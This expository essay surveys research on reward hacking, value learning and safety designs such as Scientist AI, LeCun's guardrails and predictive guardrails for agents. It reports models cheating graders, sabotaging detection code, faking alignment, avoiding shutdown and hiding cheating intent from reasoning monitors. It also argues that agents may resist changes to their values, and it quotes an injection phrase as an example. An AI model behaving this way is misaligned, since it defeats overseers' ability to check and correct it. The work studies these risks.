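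Rates were much higher the following year when models could see how a task was scored. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent. In one, o3 was asked to write a faster program but instead searched the memory of the running test for the answer that the grader had already computed, and returned that. On a larger set of tasks, where the model usually couldn't see the scoring code, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. o3 wasn't confused about the request, because when METR asked whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it said no ten times out of ten.

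In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate measured how often it cheated. On one version built from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time.

These results show that the models sometimes pursued a score at the expense of what people had asked for, but not that they wanted reward in Cohen's sense. The scores came from the tasks they were given and weren't training rewards. The models might have learned in training that passing tests is how one finishes a programming task, which would be a habit of the kind Turner describes. The effect of seeing the scoring code fits either interpretation.

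In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless examples of cheating, such as stuffing a poem with words that a crude grader rewarded. The models then preferred a less knowledgeable grader when they could choose one, and wrote a reward function that gave them a high reward when they could write their own. Neither behaviour was in the examples, so the models had learned something more general than the specific tricks they were shown. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also gave some alarming answers on unrelated subjects and tried to avoid being shut down.

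Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how this happens under realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They started with a pretrained model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat at programming tests. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test had run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

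The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour became more misaligned on every test, although nobody had trained it to behave that way. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning described pretending to be aligned. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it was still misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

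The way training presented cheating affected what the model learned from it. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model cheated just as much, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewards were the same in both cases, which suggests that reward alone doesn't determine what a model comes to value. This fits well with Turner's account, in which the same reward can strengthen different computations depending on what led to the action. A model trained on human writing may associate unauthorised cheating with other bad conduct, and further training can strengthen that association.

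The researchers supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in released models. It does show that a faulty reward can affect behaviour well beyond what it scored.

### Too much training and too little

The value function starts with no information, so it has to learn from the reward function. But the longer it learns, the more closely it also fits the reward function's mistakes. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, treats specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as two sides of this dilemma. Specification gaming happens when training changes the agent's values for the worse, and goal misgeneralisation happens when training fails to make a needed change.

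The robot can illustrate both. Each time something covers its sensor for ten minutes, the value of covering it moves halfway towards 10, from 0.7 to 5.3, then 7.7, then 8.8. If the designer stops all learning before the first accident, the robot will keep choosing the dock. But by then it may have learned to value the dock's green light instead of the charge, since the two have always gone together. If so, it will ignore a new dock with a blue light, and even repeated charging won't correct the mistake because learning has stopped.

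Statisticians sometimes stop training a model early. This works when the true pattern is simple and the model learns it before it starts to fit the noise in the data. Some researchers hope that stopping at the right moment will also work for values, because the agent will learn the intended goal, which is simple, before it learns to exploit loopholes. John Wentworth described a version of this in *Alignment by Default* (2020).

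Byrnes doubts that the intended goal is usually simpler than the unintended one. Suppose a designer wants an agent to learn not to mislead people, and punishes it whenever someone catches it misleading them. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the agent to model what others believe. Getting caught is more closely tied to the punishment, because people become annoyed when they notice. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to learn "don't get caught" first. Its values would then be wrong from the first update, so there would be no good moment to stop training.

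An agent may also stop its values from updating. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start liking them, and an agent could likewise avoid experiences that would change its values. It might also change its learning rate, which is much easier for a program than for a person. Agents with long-term goals have a general reason to resist changes to their values. Someone halfway through negotiating nuclear disarmament wouldn't accept a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But this resistance isn't inevitable, since people often welcome the ways age changes them.

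If the values stop changing early, they depend on what the agent learned first, which can vary with its training environment or even with the random numbers used to set up the network. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and is more worried about how the agent will apply its values to situations unlike any in its training. Suppose engineers find the agent's concept of human flourishing, make it highly desirable to the agent and prevent further changes. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and some future technology might fit some of them and conflict with others.

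Byrnes argues that people tend to underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". When someone asks whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. Each time, they are consulting their own reward function. An agent without human social instincts has only its learned associations to judge by.

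One commenter replied that language models such as Claude already reason well about unusual moral cases, using what they learned from human writing and from their training. The commenter also thought that much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct, and pointed out that for most of history people felt little compassion for slaves they saw every day. Byrnes anticipates the first point in his essay. He argues that science fiction has already given the models human reactions to most of the strange cases people think to ask about, so their good answers are little evidence of how they would handle cases that are new to everyone. That is a fair point, but it makes his claim hard to test before such a case arises.

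There may be no safe middle between overtraining and undertraining, because an agent can be overtrained in one respect and undertrained in another. The robot could learn to cover its sensor and still ignore the dock with the blue light. Researchers also disagree about how bad undertraining would be. Some expect an agent that gradually goes astray or makes philosophical mistakes, and others expect one that wipes out humanity. Byrnes leans towards expecting the more extreme outcomes, but he says this is an impression and he has no crisp argument for it.

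## Safety proposals built on the separation

If an agent's values can go wrong with too much training or too little, designers can try changing which of its parts have values, or where the values come from. Three proposals do this by keeping prediction separate from motivation. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build a powerful world model without motivation. LeCun keeps both parts but wants people to design the evaluator by hand and keep it fixed. Byrnes expects agents to keep learning their values from reward, and wants researchers to design rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking.

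### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no lasting goals and answers each question separately. It could tell the household robot's owner that the battery will probably run out if the robot finishes the table first, but it would not rank a full battery above a flat one. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into the means to act, goals and intelligence, and proposes limiting the means and the goals while developing the intelligence.

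Leaving out the motivation takes more than deleting a reward module, because a network can pick up goals from its training. Bengio thinks today's language models pick them up first by learning to imitate people, whose writing is full of wants and attempts to persuade, and then by learning to give answers that people reward. Scientist AI's training is meant to remove both sources of goals.

Scientist AI's training data records who said what, so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate the speakers. Suppose a neighbour writes that the robot's dock is broken. A language model would learn to continue the message. Scientist AI's data would contain the statement "the neighbour wrote that the dock is broken", and the predictor would have to estimate whether the dock really is broken. If the dock is broken 20 per cent of the time, and the neighbour sends this message in 90 per cent of cases when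 it is broken and 10 per cent when it isn't, the probability that it is broken is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs enter the data as plain facts.

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives another example, in which the words "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system as a record that someone wrote them, so they should have little power to redirect it.

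The predictor's training ignores the effects of its answers, so that it is not rewarded for its influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this consequence-invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its score depends only on how well its probabilities fit them. Ring and Orseau's prediction agent used the delusion box to make its observations easy to predict. Scientist AI's predictor would gain nothing from doing this, because nothing it causes counts towards its score. It can still forecast the effects of an answer if someone asks.

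A separate program, the scaffold, uses such forecasts to decide whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor for the chance of a specified harm if it releases the answer (h) and if it doesn't (h₀), and compares their log-odds:

excess risk = ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(h₀ / (1 − h₀))

The scaffold withholds an answer if the predicted probability that releasing it would lead to harm is above a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. Because the 30 per cent is above the threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction".

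The formula measures relative risk. Doubling the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent gives an excess of about 0.70, and doubling it from one in a million to two in a million gives about 0.69. A single threshold would treat the two cases almost the same, although the first adds 10,000 times as much risk. Designers may therefore need a limit on total risk as well.

The same check could supervise an ordinary agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. Explicit rules then determine, based on the predicted consequences, whether the agent may proceed, needs a person's approval or must choose a safer action.

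### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

A network might still develop a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because a predictor that was working towards a harmful outcome would have to underestimate the risk on many related questions. They group all the predictors that training could start from by how well they score. Their main result then puts a limit on the chance of ending up with a dangerous one:

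chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof doesn't give values for R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the errors would have to be coordinated, and that C is probably small because training never rewards a predictor for causing anything. Suppose a harmful plan has 30 steps and the predictor must underestimate the risk of each one. If each underestimate had an independent one-in-ten chance, all 30 would occur together with probability 10⁻³⁰. But errors in a neural network are often related. A single false belief, such as that a certain sedative is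 harmless, could make the predictor underestimate the risk of all 30 steps even if it had no hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind from the guarantee when they come from too little data or computing power. They also exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They state what labelling the data must achieve but give no finished method, and labelling the billions of documents that a large model learns from could be hard.

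### Predictions that change what they predict

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people realise that a machine built to make accurate predictions could succeed by making self-fulfilling ones. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that the household robot will have the table clean by dinner. If the forecast is high, the owner leaves the robot alone and it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the forecast is low, the owner gives up and unplugs it, so the table is never clean. Forecasts of 90 per cent and 0 are therefore both accurate, but the average squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 90 per cent and 0 for a forecast of 0. A predictor that was rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to get the robot unplugged.

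Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive, but something still has to choose between the two forecasts. Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the scaffold, which has to follow explicit rules that people can check. A rule that chose the 90 per cent forecast would express a preference about the world. Putting that preference in a visible rule is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the right rule.

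Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the robot shares a dock with several others, and they all read a forecast of how likely the dock is to be free. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, they all go to the dock, and it is free only 20 per cent of the time. If the forecast is lower, they stay away, and it is free 90 per cent of the time. The scaffold would then publish the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50 per cent, still 30 percentage points too high.

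The ban on feedback also has to apply to the people who run the system. If LawZero kept the versions whose published forecasts came true and discarded the rest, it would select for predictors that steer events. Bengio and colleagues forbid this and allow the outcomes of past forecasts to enter only as ordinary records in the data for a later training run. A company might find the rule hard to follow, because its customers will prefer the version with the best track record.

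### Putting the goals back

Anyone with access to the predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program. The program lists some actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carries out the most promising one and repeats. Suppose the predictor estimates that finishing the table first has a 95 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of leaving the robot with a dead battery in a dark corridor, where someone could trip over it. For charging first, the figures are 90 and 1 per cent. The robot charges first if the program rejects any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm, but finishes the table first if someone deletes that rule.

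Bengio intends to build agents in a similar way. In April 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that an honest predictor could answer questions such as how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to such agents. He acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

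A predictor can be part of an agent without being an agent itself. Some critics doubt that this distinction means much. One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. The whole system does then play chess, but the classifier still doesn't choose its outputs for their effect on the game. If it has learned only to classify moves correctly, nothing in its training favors mislabeling a move in order to win. The distinction matters because people can then also use the classifier to identify bad moves.

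*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the problem that an honest answer can be dangerous. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best answer might include building an agent to find the cure. The guardrail should withhold such an answer, but it can do so only if the predictor forecasts the harm.

The wider case for dividing agency into parts is that people already do it. A management consultant can plan how to meet a client's goals, and a doctor can choose treatment according to the wishes of a patient in a coma. An AI system could similarly supply knowledge or plans while a person supplied the goals and carried out the actions. Engineers could test each part on its own job, which would be narrower than a whole agent's.

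Motivation and perception are harder to separate when the agent has to gather information. A consultant who doesn't know what the client wants can't tell which facts to collect. Similarly, a predictor without motivation has no reason to look down the hallway before the robot chooses a dock, even when the look is worth 3. The people or scaffold around the predictor must select its data, so they direct the system's attention.

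Scientist AI is at an early stage, and the case for its design still rests mainly on theory. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to adapt existing models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, but a full-sized model would cost billions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reports that the Canadian government will support it too. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero will demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

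### A planner with fixed guardrails

LeCun's agent chooses its actions by searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. He argues that it would be safe by construction because people would hardwire guardrails into the cost. A planner with a strict rule against hitting people can't choose a plan that it predicts will hit someone, however the owner words the request, whereas a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may fail when someone words one unexpectedly.

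How strict the rule is depends on how it enters the calculation. Suppose hitting someone carries a penalty of 20 and finishing the table is worth 5. The robot will accept a 20 per cent chance of a collision to finish, because the expected penalty is 4. Raising the penalty to 2,000 lowers the highest chance it will accept from 25 per cent to 0.25 per cent. An absolute limit on the chance of a collision would prevent the robot from accepting more risk in order to finish, but in a crowded kitchen it might leave the robot with no permitted action.

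A guardrail also covers only what its designer thought to describe. If the robot is heavily penalized for human pain, it could reduce that pain by locking its owner out of the kitchen, where the knives are, or by putting painkillers in the tea. The designer could forbid both and still miss a third method. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of the cost module cursory and flawed, and his proposal doomed. He still credits LeCun for having a proposal, since most researchers in the field don't.

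Even a perfectly written guardrail checks only the predicted future. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a robot approaching an obstacle that it can't currently see. If the robot's world model has lost track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner may choose that path even though the guardrail is working as designed. By the time the obstacle comes into view, the robot may not be able to stop.

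Planning makes such errors more likely to affect what the robot does, because the planner searches for plans the model rates highly. Suppose the robot considers 100 fast routes that are all too dangerous, and the model wrongly passes each one with an independent chance of 2 per cent. A route picked at random has a 2 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the planner will choose it because it is fast. A more thorough search makes this worse unless the model also improves. Engineers can penalise plans whose outcomes the model predicts with low confidence, but this doesn't help when a wrong prediction has high confidence.

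Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained only for its task, such as MuZero's, may leave out facts that a guardrail needs. When a planner and its evaluator share a model, they can fail in the same way at the same time. Bengio told Wiblin that he sees an advantage in using one model as both agent and guardrail, because the agent then has no separate guardrail to outwit. Sharing a model may prevent that contest, but the guardrail then can't catch an error that the agent has also made.

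### Testing foresight as a guardrail

Researchers have begun to test predictive guardrails on language-model agents. These agents lack LeCun's hardwired costs, and the "world model" is usually another language model that describes what an action will do. But the tests show whether forecasting harm makes the agents act more safely.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, found clear gains in agents that operate computers. In their example, an agent gets one project running by changing the computer's main version of Python, but this can break other programs that need the old version. Before the agent takes an action, SafePred predicts the action's immediate and longer-term effects and lists any safety policies it would break. If every option is too risky, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

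Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6 per cent on two sets of tests. On one of them, WASP, agents with SafePred also did up to 21.4 per cent better at their tasks than agents whose guardrails judged only the present situation. All the attacks in WASP posed immediate risks, so that improvement is not evidence of better long-range foresight.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues reported more mixed results in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026). They tested four models on digital office work and on household tasks in a simulator. Each model worked without predictions, with predictions on request, and with a compulsory check that could block an action and make the agent revise it. The safety score for office work runs from 0 to 100, and the score for household tasks is the percentage that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

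| Model | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: compulsory | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

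Compulsory checks improved the office safety score for all four models, a better result than the paper's title suggests. The checks also increased token use about sixfold, and GLM's score for completing the work fell from 85.7 to 77.3. In the household tasks, the checks raised only Gemini's score.

Some of the household differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell by 5.5 points when predictions were optional, even though it never asked for one there. The predictions can't have caused that fall, so GLM's drop of about 7 points with compulsory checks isn't strong evidence that the checks did harm.

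Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts on recorded tasks, using seven models. Some models were accurate overall but missed many of the dangerous actions. This can easily happen when danger is rare, because if 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that calls everything safe is 95 per cent accurate. Several models also got much worse at spotting risks more than one action ahead, which is a serious weakness for a planner that must predict ten minutes ahead.

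In their most revealing test, the researchers gave Qwen bad predictions. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, its office safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 but task completion fell to 13.7. The agent apparently broke fewer rules because it got less done. So a higher safety score doesn't show that an agent has used a prediction well, and tests of guardrails also have to measure useful work.

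Accurate forecasts weren't enough to prevent rule-breaking either. In another version, a program tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because Qwen still broke rules later in the task. In one recorded run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without checking anything else.

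The two studies used different tests, models and scoring, so they don't directly contradict each other. SafePred also gave its agents advice on their whole plan, which could explain some of its success. Together, the studies suggest that compulsory checks can help, but that the benefit depends on what happens between the forecast and the action.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

LeCun's guardrails are fixed, but an agent that learns from experience also needs a reward. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers have neglected the question of what the reward should be. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may contain only a few paragraphs on it. A small change to the reward can produce a completely different agent. If you swap the rewards for winning and losing at Othello, the same program will become skilled at losing.

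*Reward Function Design* uses the word "behaviourist" for a reward that depends only on the agent's outward actions or the state of the world. The robot's reward for a finished table is behaviourist, and so is a person's rating of a chatbot's answer. A curiosity bonus isn't, because it depends on what the agent's world model predicted.

Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards eventually teach a capable agent to conceal things, because they can punish only what someone detects. Suppose the owner has told the robot not to carry plates in a tall stack. Stacking them saves time worth 2, and the owner notices 30 per cent of the time and subtracts 5. Breaking the rule earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to do it. If the owner doubles the penalty, the average falls to −1. But if the robot then stacks plates only when the owner is upstairs, and gets caught 10 per cent of the time,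 the average rises to 1, and this gain from hiding grows with the penalty.

Byrnes expects an agent to generalise from such lessons and learn that breaking rules is good whenever nobody finds out. It might behave well in the laboratory until it could copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power. He thinks this applies to future agents that learn as brains do, and also to language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating text.

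Better monitoring weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. If the owner noticed 95 per cent of tall stacks, breaking the rule would earn −2.75 on average even with the original penalty. Byrnes answers that a sufficiently clever agent will find something the monitoring misses. His prediction that nearly all current rewards will fail in this way is harder to defend. In Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking, telling a model that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced its wider misalignment, even though the rewards stayed the same. So what an agent learns from a behaviourist reward depends on more than which actions go unpunished.

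### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes takes human social drives as evidence that other kinds of reward are possible. He imagines that an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a small treat for his spouse if he presses a button that will destroy a planet of happy aliens. Nobody will ever know, and the aliens are too far away for anything from them to reach him. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. In his theory, the brain's reward function reacts to that thought immediately, even though he can't be caught.

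Recognising which thoughts are about suffering is another case of the interface problem, and Byrnes proposes another learned predictor to solve it. Built-in circuits that detect faces, voices and human touch train this predictor when a person is present. It stops learning when nobody is there but keeps producing rewards, so it also reacts to thoughts of people who are far away.

The pause in learning is essential. Suppose the household robot has learned from seeing its owner upset that the owner's distress is worth −4. It breaks a vase while the owner is out, and hiding the pieces would save time worth 2. The predicted distress lowers the plan's value to −2, so the robot leaves the pieces where they are. If the predictor kept learning in the empty room, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no upset face to confirm the forecast, the −4 would shrink to −2, then −1. After two such occasions, hiding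 the pieces would be worth 1, and the robot would have learned that the owner's feelings don't matter when the owner isn't there.

Byrnes also describes a drive for approval, which people can satisfy by imagining that someone they admire is watching. He identifies the result with pride, and guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. Pride can reward someone for acting honestly now, whatever the eventual outcome. This matters for safety because some goals concern what happens along the way. An agent that only wants people to end up in control could take over and hand back power later, which wanting them to remain in control would rule out. The drive can also work against honesty, since someone who wants to impress a friend tomorrow has a reason to lie today.

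Human drives are an imperfect model for a machine. People with compassion and pride still deceive and mistreat one another, and Byrnes claims only that these drives sometimes lead to kindness. Designers would also need to adjust the strength of each drive carefully, because people with an extreme version of almost any drive tend to have serious problems. Tests might miss an important error, such as compassion for other AIs but not for humans. Byrnes calls his ideas a starter pack, and nobody has yet used them to train an agent like the one he describes.

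An agent might also learn to conceal its thoughts, not just its actions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention. Byrnes's predictor might be harder to fool because it would read the world model directly and learn only in certain situations, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

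### Whether one number is enough

Another objection applies to any reward that ends up as a single number. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that agents with several objectives may need a separate reward for each. They were replying to other researchers, but the problem also affects Byrnes's proposal. Because the rewards are added together, a large enough reward for hiding the broken vase can outweigh the robot's motive to be honest. If the thought of the owner's distress is worth −4, for example, the robot will hide the vase whenever doing so is worth 5.

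With separate rewards, the designer could have the robot consider saving time only when choosing among plans that are honest enough. The owner could also change the balance later without retraining the part that recognises distress. But the robot still has to choose one plan, so someone has to decide what counts as honest enough and what the robot should do when no plan qualifies. Byrnes's scorecard already keeps many forecasts separate until the steering subsystem combines them, so his design could include a veto, although he hasn't worked out what the rule should be.

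A commenter on *Reward Function Design* would keep the single number but make the agent averse to risk. The value of resources w would be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how cautious the agent is. With α = 1, a certain payment of 2 is worth about 0.86. An 80 per cent chance of seizing unlimited resources is worth at most 0.80, so the agent would do better to take the payment and cooperate. The commenter believes that this works whatever the agent wants the resources for. That would be a great advantage, but the curve describes the reward the designer writes, and training may not give the agent values with the same shape.
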